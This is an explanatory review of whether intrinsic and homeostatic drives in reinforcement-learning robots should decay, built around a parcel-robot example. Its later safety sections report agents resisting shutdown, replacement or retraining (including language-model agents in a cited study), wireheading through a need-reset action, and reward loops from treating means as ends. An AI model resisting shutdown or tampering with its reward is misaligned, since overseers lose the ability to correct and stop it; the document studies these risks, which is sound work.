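In one test, each life lasted 200 episodes and had a single hidden goal that stayed in place. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward only returning to it. Visit-count and curiosity rewards kept distracting agents after they had found the goal. The learned reward therefore produced something like decay, triggered by finding the goal rather than by a schedule.

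The results differed when the task changed. In each episode, the agent could collect object A, B or C. A was worth 1 or −1, C was worth the opposite, and B was always worth −0.5. The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes over a lifetime of 1,000. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after each swap, while agents trained on the extrinsic reward, with or without a visit-count bonus, took longer.

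The network had also learned to give negative rewards for collecting the currently best object in the last few episodes before a swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it was less committed to the old object when the values changed. Neither an intrinsic reward that had decayed to zero nor a constant novelty bonus could have done this.

However, the swaps came at regular intervals, and the network had been trained on the same schedule over many lifetimes. The experiment does not show that it would adapt to changes that come at unpredictable times or differ in kind from those in training. All the tests also took place in small grid worlds.

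Performance was much worse when the network received only the current step instead of the agent's history. It also fell in several tasks, including the one with swaps, when the network was trained to maximise the return of each episode instead of the whole lifetime. Trying an unfamiliar object may bring a loss in that episode, and only a lifetime objective counts the rewards the agent later gains from what it learned.

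### Learning to explore from the task reward alone

But the same study provides strong evidence that an agent can explore without intrinsic reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned intrinsic reward with RL², an earlier method that uses no intrinsic reward and trains a policy with memory to maximise extrinsic reward over whole lifetimes. After training on many related tasks, the RL² policy explores at the start of a new life because exploring led to more extrinsic reward in previous ones. RL² outperformed the learned intrinsic reward, partly because its policy had already learned to move around the grid, while the other agents began each life with a random policy.

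Lidayan and colleagues observed this kind of learning on a problem with two options, one rewarded 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Each life consisted of ten choices. Agents trained only on extrinsic reward over the whole life explored too much at first, then learned over many lives to explore less, until they approached the best strategy. When the researchers added a reward for sticking with whichever option had succeeded first, the agents settled on a worse strategy, because the first success sometimes came from the poor option. The same signal sped up learning and left the best strategy unchanged when it was used as a shaping reward that cancels over a lifetime.

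An agent can therefore learn how much to explore without any lasting intrinsic reward, if its training covers many lives in environments like the one it will face. Outside that range, the advantage may shift to a learned intrinsic reward. When Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did poorly because its policy depended on the old controls. The learned intrinsic reward still worked for new agents because it rewarded what happened rather than which action the agent took. It also worked for agents with extra actions and for agents that used Q-learning, which it had not been trained with.

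A robot's learned policy may stop working if its motors wear or its owners later modify its body. This is an argument for keeping an intrinsic reward, because a reward for finding out useful things could help the robot learn a new policy.

### The horizon of a working robot

Even a robot that plans perfectly can undervalue exploration if its discount factor is too low for its working life. Suppose the parcel robot takes one step per second, uses γ = 0.99 and needs an hour to explore the new wing. A reward an hour away counts for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its undiscounted value. No realistic shortcut could justify the hour of exploration, even if the robot used it every day for ten years. For a reward an hour away to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.9998.

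A designer may have chosen γ for reasons unrelated to how long the robot will work. In the worm experiment, the bird planned with γ = 0.99 so that its calculations would converge, but its success was measured by the undiscounted total of worms it ate in 10,000 steps. An intrinsic reward that arrives as soon as the robot enters a new corridor can make up for the short horizon that such a γ gives.

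Letting the exploration bonus decay to zero is therefore reasonable for a robot that has practised in many changing buildings, was trained to maximise its return over entire deployments, and will work in buildings of the same kind. A robot that learned one unchanging building by ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.99 gives little weight to distant rewards and was never trained on a building that changed, so it has nothing to replace the bonus. Once β reached zero, only random actions would take it into the new wing.

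## Drives that are meant to last in embodied agents

Removing the reward for a drive can change an agent's task, whereas removing an exploration bonus does not if the agent explores well enough without it. If the designer wants the parcel robot to deliver parcels and also to keep its battery charged and its motors cool, removing the reward for charging changes the robot's task. The argument for decay is valid only if extrinsic return is the sole measure of success, which is not the case for such a robot.

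### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Keramati and Gutkin combined it with reinforcement learning. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, …, h_N), with one number for each variable the body regulates. The drive is the distance from H to the set point H*:

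D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive rises, and the reward is again the fall in D. The animal learns from both its internal state and its surroundings, so it can value the same place when hungry but not when full.

The exponents also determine how needs interact. Let h₁ be the parcel robot's missing charge and h₂ the excess heat in its motors, and set n = 4 and m = 2. When the motors are cool, D = h₁², as in the earlier battery example, and charging from h₁ = 0.8 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.55. If the motors are hot, with h₂ = 0.8, the same charge gives only 0.26. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* reports that animals show this competition between needs, and that eating past the set point gives a negative reward. Similarly, if the designer put the battery's set point at 80 percent to reduce wear, charging past that point would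 give the robot a negative reward.

A drive can also make an agent act before it has a need. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept their temperature closer to the set point. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged could learn to recharge before a long trip.

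### A robot's battery over one day

A drive's effect can change even when β is constant. Suppose the parcel robot leaves its dock at 8:00 with a full battery and uses 10 percentage points of charge per hour. D is h², and β is 1 all day. Every two hours, the robot passes a charger while carrying a parcel that is 10 steps from its desk. The table shows the weighted reward for adding 10 percentage points of charge, and the longest stop for which that reward makes up for delivering the parcel late. Here γ = 0.99, and the robot receives the reward at the end of the stop.

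| Time | Charge left | Reward for 10 points more | Longest worthwhile stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 100% | none | none |
| 10:00 | 80% | 0.03 | 3 steps |
| 12:00 | 60% | 0.07 | 7 steps |
| 14:00 | 40% | 0.11 | 11 steps |
| 16:00 | 20% | 0.15 | 15 steps |
| 17:00, after a full recharge | 100% | none | none |

The incentive to charge grows fivefold between 10:00 and 16:00 and disappears after the recharge, although β never changes, so the drive interferes least with deliveries when the robot doesn't need to charge. A decay schedule would lower the incentive at every level of charge. With β at 0.01, even a one-step stop would not be worthwhile at 20 percent charge.

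*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes robots designed to have zero motivation until the drive reaches an activation level. With an activation level of D = 0.16, the parcel robot would have no incentive to charge until noon.

### Balancing two nutrients

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) tested how the weights on two lasting drives affect an agent's behaviour. The agent was a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints, living in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplied a different nutrient, and the animal's levels of both fell slowly and continuously. The animal died if either level moved more than 1 away from its set point, which took about 6,700 steps without food.

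The reward was 100 times the fall in the drive, minus small penalties for tilting the body and for motor effort. The animals got no separate reward for walking or finding food, but they learned to do both. The choice of reward followed *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021), in which rewards based on the change in the drive worked better than other homeostatic rewards.

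The researchers trained animals with different weights on the two needs, from equal weights to 16 times as much on blue as on red. They then froze each policy and gave the animal food that contained both nutrients in a fixed, often unbalanced ratio, so it could not get the right amount of both. Animals with equal weights compromised between too much of one nutrient and too little of the other. As the weight on blue increased, the animals came closer to regulating blue alone, and their red levels strayed further from the set point. These results are averages over animals that survived 8,000 steps and exclude conditions with too few survivors.

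The experiment had no task reward and no decay schedule, but it illustrates what happens when a drive is given less weight. Lowering the relative weight on red changed the animals' diet rather than bringing them closer to some correct way of feeding that the drive had obscured.

The animals' behavior depended on their bodies as well as the weights. In another version, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. With the same reward function, these animals ate both foods only when they were short of both nutrients.

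### Hunger as a reason to explore

A lasting drive can also partly replace an exploration bonus. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), an agent had to find food in one of three places. The right place provided food 90 percent of the time, and the food moved with probability 0.01 at each step, or about 20 times in a life of 2,000 steps. Starting from its set point, the agent would starve after 20 steps without food.

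The reward came from the agent's energy level, with a constant scale and no novelty bonus. Agents that could observe only their energy level did not survive long. Agents that had a memory and also observed their previous action could work out from the change in energy whether that action had provided food. They learned to search for the food when it moved, and they survived much longer.

The drive therefore gave the agent a reason to explore, but the agent also needed the right inputs to explore well. Its policy was frozen during the tests, so it had learned to search during training, when the food moved in the same way. Hunger might not help it with a different kind of change, and would give a well-fed agent little reason to look for something better. A battery drive would make the parcel robot search for a new charger if the old one broke, but would not send it into a new wing while the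 old charger worked.

### The case from mortality and vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues argue for lasting drives on broader grounds in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025, revised 2026). They call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never recover, and vulnerable if changes to its sensors, motors or policy can make such a state more likely. In most simulations, a robot that falls over starts a new episode, so it is not mortal in this sense.

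Their argument has three steps:

1. A mortal body drifts towards failure unless the agent keeps working against it, so the agent needs a lasting drive to maintain itself.
2. In an open-ended world, the agent can't foresee every threat, so it should also keep many future options open. The researchers measure this by empowerment, which is zero once the agent can no longer act.
3. To keep its options open for a long time, the agent has to learn how its body and its surroundings work, and this knowledge should help it in new situations.

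If they are right, letting these drives decay removes the agent's incentive both to learn and to maintain itself.

Christov-Moore and colleagues present a research proposal and report no experiments of their own. They suggest simulations in which a sensor becomes less precise as damage builds up, or a motor weakens as energy runs low. Their evidence comes from other researchers' work, including homeostatic agents that use their internal state to switch between policies, an experiment on food sharing, and the Maximum Occupancy Principle.

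Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give a full account of the food-sharing work. In the simplest version, one agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. Passing always carried a risk of going hungry, so an agent with only its own drive did best by always eating. Agents that could observe the partner's hunger still rarely shared. They shared when the partner's drive became part of their own:

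D = D(own) + 0.5 D(partner)

In a larger version, the agents had to infer the partner's need from outward signals. Pairs survived about 350 steps when the agent with food merely observed this need, and 2,147 steps when the need was part of its drive. With both, they survived up to 2,812 steps.

The factor of 0.5 is also a weight. Lowering it to zero produces the agent that keeps the food for itself, so further training at zero should end the sharing. Information about the partner alone did not replace the drive, because using it did not increase the agent's reward.

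### The Maximum Occupancy Principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, do without extrinsic reward altogether. Under their Maximum Occupancy Principle, an agent tries to keep its behaviour as varied as possible over its whole future. In the simplest version, it maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(A | sₜ) ]

where H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of its choice of action in state sₜ. If the agent picks among nine actions with equal probability, the entropy is ln 9, or about 2.2. If it has only one possible action, the entropy is zero. A dead agent can only stay dead, so it earns nothing from then on.

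Staying alive therefore matters without a separate reward for it. Suppose the agent is two steps from starvation and two steps from food. Two random moves earn about 4.4, but the agent will very probably starve. It does better to walk straight to the food. That earns nothing for two steps because the moves don't vary, but if the agent can then act freely for a long time, the rest of its life is worth up to 215 at γ = 0.99.

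Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this behaviour in a grid world with four rooms and a food source in each. The agent went almost directly to food when its energy was low and otherwise wandered through all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one food source, and an agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the grid. A simulated four-legged robot also learned to stand and walk with no reward for either.

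There is no extrinsic reward here for the intrinsic one to distort, so the question of whether β should decay does not arise. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual view that curiosity serves reward. Under this principle, rewards such as food are only a means of continuing to live and explore. A parcel robot built this way would deliver parcels only if that helped it keep its options open, for instance if each delivery earned it time at the charger.

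#### Surviving and keeping options open

These experiments give less support to the second step of the argument from mortality. In one, the agent had to move a cart without letting the pole on it tip too far. An agent rewarded only for staying alive kept the pole almost upright, the safest position. The agent that followed the Maximum Occupancy Principle kept swinging it from side to side. A drive to survive can therefore produce a narrow routine, while a drive for variety makes the agent take risks.

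Another version of the principle also rewards varied outcomes. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made half of the cart's track unpredictable, agents with this added reward spent more time on that half, which in some settings significantly shortened their lives.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns worlds with unknown threats, where a narrow routine eventually fails. But the agents in the grid and cart experiments faced no unknown threats, because they calculated their policies from a complete model of the world. A test of the argument would have to introduce a kind of damage or danger absent from training, and compare agents with and without decayed drives.

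### Weights that follow the body's condition

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes weights that change with the agent's condition throughout its life. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. The agent keeps track of variables such as energy, heat and strain, each with a preferred range, and chooses the action with the highest value of

w_H R_H + w_A R_A + w_E R_E

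R_H measures how well an action keeps the body stable now, R_A how well it avoids predicted trouble, and R_E how much the agent would learn from it. The weights on these three terms add up to 1 and depend on how far the body is from its limits, how much danger the agent predicts, and how uncertain the agent is. When stability is at risk, actions that protect it take priority over exploration.

For example, the parcel robot might put 0.8 of the weight on stability and 0.05 on learning when its battery is at 10 percent, and 0.1 on stability and 0.7 on learning after a recharge. If a new wing opened, the robot would charge first and then explore. A decay schedule could not produce this behaviour, because it lowers the weight on learning over time regardless of battery level.

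Candia-Rivera proposes experiments comparing the full system with versions that lack one or two of its parts, but reports no results. The formula also doesn't specify how the weights should change in response to a need. The framework allows an agent in trouble to act more cautiously or to search more widely. A robot with a low battery should go straight to its charger if the charger works, but it needs to search for another if the charger is broken.

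Varying the weight can give a robot an incentive to waste energy if the reward is the fall in a drive. Suppose D = h² and the designer sets the weight at each step equal to h, so that charging matters more when the battery is low. As the battery drains gradually from full to h = 0.8, the robot loses about 0.34 in weighted reward. If it then recharges fully in one step, it gains 0.8 × 0.64, or about 0.51. Each such cycle therefore earns it 0.17 before discounting. The designer can avoid this by making the drive itself steeper, for example D = h³, and keeping β constant. Candia-Rivera's basic formula for combining a task reward with bodily needs also avoids the problem, because it subtracts a penalty for the current need and gives no reward for relieving it.

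### When survival serves the task

A flat battery stops deliveries, so the task reward alone may be enough to make the robot recharge, depending on the discount factor.

Suppose the parcel robot is at a charger with enough charge for 60 more steps. Charging takes 100 steps. The next delivery takes 50, but afterwards the robot will not have enough charge to get back. If it recharges first, it can make a delivery every 50 steps indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, one last delivery is worth 0.61 and recharging first is worth 0.56, so the best policy for the task is to deliver the parcel and run out of power. With γ = 0.999, the last delivery is worth 0.95 and recharging first is worth about 17.6, so the robot recharges.

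A drive can make the robot choose to recharge at γ = 0.99. If a full battery lasts 600 steps and D = h², a constant β of 0.1 adds about 0.07 to the advantage of recharging, which is enough to change the decision. If β then decayed to zero and the robot kept training, the best policy would again be to run out of power. Raising γ would solve the problem without a drive, although a longer horizon can make learning harder.

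Training conditions also affect what the robot learns. If a technician carries it back to its dock whenever the battery runs out, the robot may learn that a flat battery causes only a short delay. The task reward does not account for the technician's time unless the designer includes it.

A drive can also signal a problem long before it affects the task. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a four-legged robot whose motors heat up under heavy loads, which can trigger a protective shutdown and cut a long task short. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, they gave the policy the motor temperatures as an input and added rewards for respecting thermal limits. A task reward with a long horizon would also favour cool motors, but the robot might have to overheat many times before it learned to keep them cool.

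In these cases the drive serves the task, and the designer could let it decay once the robot reliably maintains itself in order to do the task. This is safe only if the robot has learned over a long enough horizon and from failures with realistic consequences. Decay also has little benefit, because a battery drive with a small constant β reduces extrinsic return only slightly.

### When survival does not serve the task

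Sometimes a robot should protect itself more than its task reward implies. Suppose a shortcut saves the parcel robot 5 steps on a 10-step delivery but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it. With γ = 0.999, the time saved adds about 0.005 to the robot's expected discounted reward, and the risk to future deliveries subtracts about 0.002, so the robot takes the shortcut. But if a new robot costs the owner as much as 2,000 deliveries are worth, the expected replacement cost per trip is the value of 0.2 deliveries. That is more than the 0.1 deliveries gained by saving 5 steps, since the robot makes one delivery every 50 steps.

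The owner wants the robot to preserve itself, but the task reward leaves this out. The designer can add a penalty for destroying the robot or give the robot a lasting drive to avoid damage. Either way, the weight reflects how much the owner values the robot, and if it decayed to zero, the robot would act as if it had no value. Training would then converge to the best policy for a reward that omits something the owner wants.

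The weight on a lasting drive also has an upper limit, even when it is right to keep that weight constant. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, the owner may want it to make the delivery even if it runs out of power afterwards. When that delivery is a few steps away and worth 10, a battery drive with D between 0 and 1 cannot outweigh it at a β of 1, but could at a β of 100.

It is harder to say whose objective survival is when neither the robot's owner nor the people it serves want its survival for its own sake. Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent's condition to matter to it because of how it exists, and "not as an externally imposed value". But in the experiments they rely on, the researchers chose the objective. Yoshida and colleagues chose the set points and the drive function, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose to maximise variety and decided which states counted as death.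 A mortal agent needs some reason to maintain itself if it is to last, but it can be mortal without having one. For example, a simulated robot that can die will still run its battery flat if its only reward is for the next delivery.

Whether the weight on a battery drive should decay depends on whether someone wants the robot to keep its battery charged beyond what deliveries require, not on whether the drive is called intrinsic or extrinsic. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* calls homeostasis an "extrinsic motivation" but treats it as an open-ended objective. A battery drive is also extrinsic under Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' definition, which counts a reward as intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of what happens next. If nobody wants the extra charge, a lasting drive has no benefit to set against its drawbacks, which could include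 resistance to being shut down, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

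## Lasting drives as a safety question

People need to be able to redirect, correct and switch off a robot. A drive with a constant weight gives the robot a reason to act that doesn't come from people's instructions. Decay might remove that reason, so safety could be an argument for decay even when the drive barely affects the task.

### A second goal

The conflict can be mild. With β = 1 and 20 percent of its charge left, the parcel robot would keep someone waiting for up to 15 steps while it charged. Its owner might accept that for ordinary parcels but not for urgent medicine. Steven Byrnes warns that an AI may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of what people want, and his warning also applies to a battery drive.

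A capable robot may not need a lasting drive to stay charged. If its only goal is to do what its supervisor asks, and it can predict that an empty battery would prevent this, it will recharge as a means to that end. It then has no reason to protect its charge against the supervisor's wishes, which matters more as robots become more powerful. But this works only if the robot plans far enough ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the parcel robot preferred one last delivery to recharging.

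*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a means can lead to very bad results. For the parcel robot, suppose an order arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. Once an order arrives, the robot must spend at least one step at a charger, which costs its owner 1, before it makes a delivery worth 20. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

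If the designer rewards each step at the charger with 1 instead of penalizing it, completing the cycle yields about 0.21 per step, while staying at the charger yields 1. The best policy under this reward is to stay there forever, which gives the owner −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

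The theorem covers only that example, in which the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. If the agent is instead rewarded for reducing a drive, a robot that sits at the charger with a full battery earns nothing.

### Resistance to shutdown

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival drive, since it can't earn any task reward once it is off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cautions that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them together, so whether the agent has reason overall to avoid shutdown depends on what its goals are and how much weight each has.

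If the parcel robot expects no reward of any kind after shutdown, its deliveries give it much more reason to stay on than its drive does. At γ = 0.999, its future deliveries are worth about 19.5, and it loses all of that if someone turns it off. The drive's future rewards for charging, minus its losses as the battery drains, total at most βD, where D is the robot's present need. With 20 percent of its charge left, D is 0.64, so at β = 0.1 the drive adds at most 0.064 to the value of staying on. With a full battery, the drive makes shutdown slightly attractive, because the robot would avoid the small losses that come as its battery drains.

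Other lasting drives give a much stronger incentive to avoid shutdown. Under the Maximum Occupancy Principle, an agent that could choose freely among nine actions forever would lose about 220 in discounted return at γ = 0.99 if it treated shutdown as death. The danger therefore depends on the drive's form as well as its weight.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to avoid drastic actions. But permanent shutdown is also irreversible, and by their definitions it leaves the agent with zero empowerment.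 The same caution would make the agent avoid shutdown, unless it cared more about people's control than about its own future options.

Experiments with language models show that leaving out bodily drives is not enough to stop agents from protecting themselves. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language-model agents decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept deletion or hand their work to a replacement. A simulated person made each request, and the agents could act through simulated tools. Across 142 scenarios, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4 percent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 to 64 percent across models. In 70 percent of the episodes where agents acted this way, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

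Zhang and colleagues attribute the incentive to the agent's objective rather than to a survival instinct. Some agents gave their own fate as the reason, and others gave the task. Agents blocked the outcome in 24 percent of episodes when the scenario threatened them with deletion, and in 12 percent when it threatened them with restriction. So what an agent stands to lose affects its behaviour, although none of these scenarios involved a battery or a body.

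Training can also create a preference about shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises research showing that a reinforcement learner can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them or to seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this respect. It also describes a proof that no ordinary reward scale can express the rule that an agent must never disobey a stop command, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward. The designer therefore has to rank the stop command above every reward, which lowering β does not do.

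### Drives that can be satisfied

A lasting drive may still be safer than some of the alternatives. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that the greater danger is an agent that maximises a single quantity without limit. Pihlakas would give an agent several needs, each with a set point, and penalise it for being above or below any of them:

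−Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Here xᵢ is the current level of need i, xᵢ* is its set point and wᵢ is its weight. Because the deviations are squared, a large failure on one need counts for more than several small ones, and the agent can't make up for neglecting one need by oversupplying another. An agent told to make 100 paperclips would stop at about 100 and stay idle until something changed. Beren Millidge similarly argues in the essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that a bounded, fairly easy objective gives an agent much less incentive to seek power.

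Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept new set points, since it is designed on the assumption that they may change. The formula alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the parcel robot has a full battery and its owner wants to lower the set point to 80 percent to reduce wear. If the robot judges the change by its present set point, it expects a permanent deviation of 0.2. With D = h², this lowers its drive return by about 0.04β, which gives the robot a tiny incentive to resist. Pihlakas lists the acceptance of new targets among the problems that still need work.

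Recurring needs are another open problem. A battery drive has a limit at any given moment, but the robot will need electricity for as long as it runs. An agent that looked far ahead might try to secure its supply for years, even if it was idle today. Pihlakas's argument also covers only the bounded part of the objective. The parcel robot can always earn more reward by delivering more parcels, and adding a battery drive doesn't change that.

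### Tampering with a bounded reward

A learner can still go wrong even when a drive's total reward is limited. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested this on grid puzzles with a reward for relieving three needs, at a constant weight of 1. An agent could earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one episode. Some agents also had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero, as if the parcel robot could set its battery gauge to full without charging. Using such an action is known as wireheading, which means triggering the reward directly instead of doing what it is meant to encourage.

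On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents learned to solve the puzzle reliably in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On a second puzzle, the figures were 20 of 20 without it and 0 of 20 with it. The agents with the reset action collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum reward available from meeting their needs, but solving the puzzle as well would have at least doubled their total reward.

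The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they used the reset action less often than chance, so they had not simply become fixated on resetting their needs. Frequent small rewards for relieving needs may have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but the study did not test this explanation.

The result also depended on the penalty for using the reset action. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. So the designer could fix the problem without removing the drive, but only by knowing about the reset action and penalizing it enough.

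Metoyer then asked whether an automated search would find a drive that resisted this kind of tampering. The search adjusted the reward's four needs, again with a constant weight of 1, and trained agents on two puzzles. Metoyer tested the selected reward on a third puzzle not used in the search.

The searched reward transferred fairly well to the new puzzle. Averaged over training, agents with it succeeded in 46 percent of episodes, compared with 0.4 percent for agents with only the task reward and 6 percent for agents with a novelty bonus. But only 4 of its 20 runs ended with the agent reliably solving the puzzle, while agents with a hand-designed drive solved it in all 20. Like the searched reward, the hand-designed drive rewarded new views, but its other two needs responded only to picking up the key and opening the locked door.

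The intrinsic reward found by the search did not resist tampering. On the key-and-door puzzle, adding a free reset action lowered the average success rate over training from 83 to 14 percent. Agents with only the task reward had reached 29 percent, so a drive that the agent could satisfy by itself was worse than none. The search had never included a reset action, so it did not select for rewards that would still work with one.

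Both studies used small puzzles and one learning algorithm, and neither lowered the weight during training. A decaying weight would eventually have made the reset action worthless, but agents that had learned almost nothing by then might have struggled to find the goal without the drive.

### A persistent drive inside a persistent boundary

A designer who can't make a drive safe through its weight or form can instead limit how the agent acts on it. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes an agent with two main parts. The "id" is a drive that lasts from one task to the next and influences whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. The "ego" is a reasoning model that works out how to do it. A boundary around both outlasts any single task and controls which observations the agent trusts, what it remembers, which consequences can change the drive and what the agent may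 do.

The drive may lead the agent to attempt an action, but a separate authorisation system decides whether the action goes ahead. The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions, issue itself credentials or erase the record of its actions. When its battery is low, for example, the parcel robot could request a charger on another floor, but the building's access system would decide whether to open the door. This fits the conclusion that a stop command must be kept outside the reward.

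Shkolnikov tested only the claim that a useful drive can arise in a very simple controller. The experiment used a simulated body in a dish with a moving food source. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers steered the body for a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When that lifetime ended, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. No controller received a reward, so there was no reward weight β to decay. Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages and three independent runs.

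When the controllers needed their sensors to stay near the food, they spent 68, 74 and 86 percent of their time there in the three runs. The best constant push without sensing kept the body there 41 percent of the time. In an easier version, however, the controllers used an unintended trick of pushing steadily backwards, which kept the body too slow to turn and left it just inside the food zone.

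Halfway through another test, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right signals of the food sensor. Controllers that could no longer adapt kept steering the old way and spent less than 1 percent of their time near food. Populations that continued to mutate recovered to above 41 percent in all three runs. This supports keeping some ability to adapt when the world changes, but the same ability could gradually remove safe behaviour if unsafe behaviour helped the agent persist. Shkolnikov sees this risk as implied by the results, though the experiment did not test it.

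The experiment did not include the reasoning model, the boundary or any attempt to shut the system down. Shkolnikov also notes that if such agents could copy themselves, stopping one copy would not stop the rest. The proposal describes where controls should go, but there is no evidence yet that they would restrain a capable agent with a lasting drive.

### Whether decay removes the drive

Lowering β to zero changes the reward immediately, but the policy changes only through further training. Millidge argues more generally that a trained policy condenses much experience with one particular reward, so it can't be expected to adapt at once when the reward changes.

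In the two-room example, suppose the agent chooses a room each morning and stores one value for each. After training with β = 1, the values are 10 for room A and 13 for room B. The designer then sets β to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step in room B moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards 0.8 plus 0.9 times its current value. The value falls towards 8 but takes 92 steps to drop below 10. Until then, the agent still prefers room B. If training stops when β reaches zero, the agent prefers room B permanently.

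This preference corrects itself because the agent keeps visiting the room it overrates, but a learned avoidance may persist. Suppose a drive to keep its motors cool taught the parcel robot to stay off a steep ramp. After the drive's weight reaches zero, the robot still has a low value estimate for the ramp, and it gets no new experience there unless it explores. A robot that had learned to keep away from the person who switches it off could likewise keep avoiding that person after the drive's weight reaches zero.

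A habit can also survive if dropping it would not earn the robot more task reward. If two routes to the desk are equally fast and the robot learned from the drive to take the one past the charger, the delivery reward alone does not favour the other route.

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Minding Motivation*. They trained agents on five grid maps with no intrinsic reward or with one of three: a visit-count bonus, a reward for varied actions, or a curiosity reward based on prediction error. They also tested each intrinsic reward with generalized reward matching, the correction that leaves the best policies unchanged. They ran each of the seven variants ten times on every map and tuned β for each map and method.

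The researchers measured the effect on behaviour by comparing how much time the trained agents and agents with no intrinsic reward spent in each square. The score is 0 if the times are identical and 2 if the agents never use the same squares. On the four maps where they calculated it, the score ranged from 0.27 to 0.99 without the correction, and averaged 0.59 without it and 0.60 with it. A score of 0.6 means that an agent would have to spend about 30 percent of its time in different squares to match the comparison agent.

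A correction that should leave the best policy unchanged did not bring behaviour closer to that of agents without intrinsic reward. Agents with the visit-count bonus also tended to wander off the direct route late in training, even though that bonus fades with experience. However, the bonus had not reached zero, and the study does not compare two groups of agents that both trained without intrinsic reward, so some of the difference may be chance. The difference was also not always harmful. On one map, all 10 runs with the visit-count bonus learned the task, while 2 of 10 runs without intrinsic reward failed to learn it. On a map with four rooms, though, most intrinsic rewards lowered the score.

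Pham and colleagues' decision problems are closer to a direct test, since agents kept some bad habits after a misleading bonus had decayed. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, useful behaviour collapsed as the weight approached zero. Both cases involve exploration bonuses. No one seems to have trained an agent with a bodily drive, lowered the drive's weight to zero and measured how long the agent goes on protecting itself, or whether it still resists shutdown.

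Some agents could respond to a new weight at once. Millidge describes an experiment in which animals deprived of salt for the first time immediately sought out salty water they had previously disliked. Millidge proposes that an artificial agent could do something similar by learning a separate value for each reward and combining them when it acts. In the two-room example, the agent would store 8 for the task and 5 for the intrinsic reward in room B. If the designer set β to zero, room B's total would drop from 13 to 8, and the agent would choose room A the next morning without retraining.

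The separate values are exact only for the policy the agent followed while learning them, and Millidge calls the evidence for this kind of control in large systems speculative. If it worked, people could turn a drive down when it interfered and turn it up again later. In an agent with a single combined policy, a drive may still influence behavior after its weight reaches zero, so the designer would have to test what the agent does when its battery is low or someone reaches for the off switch.
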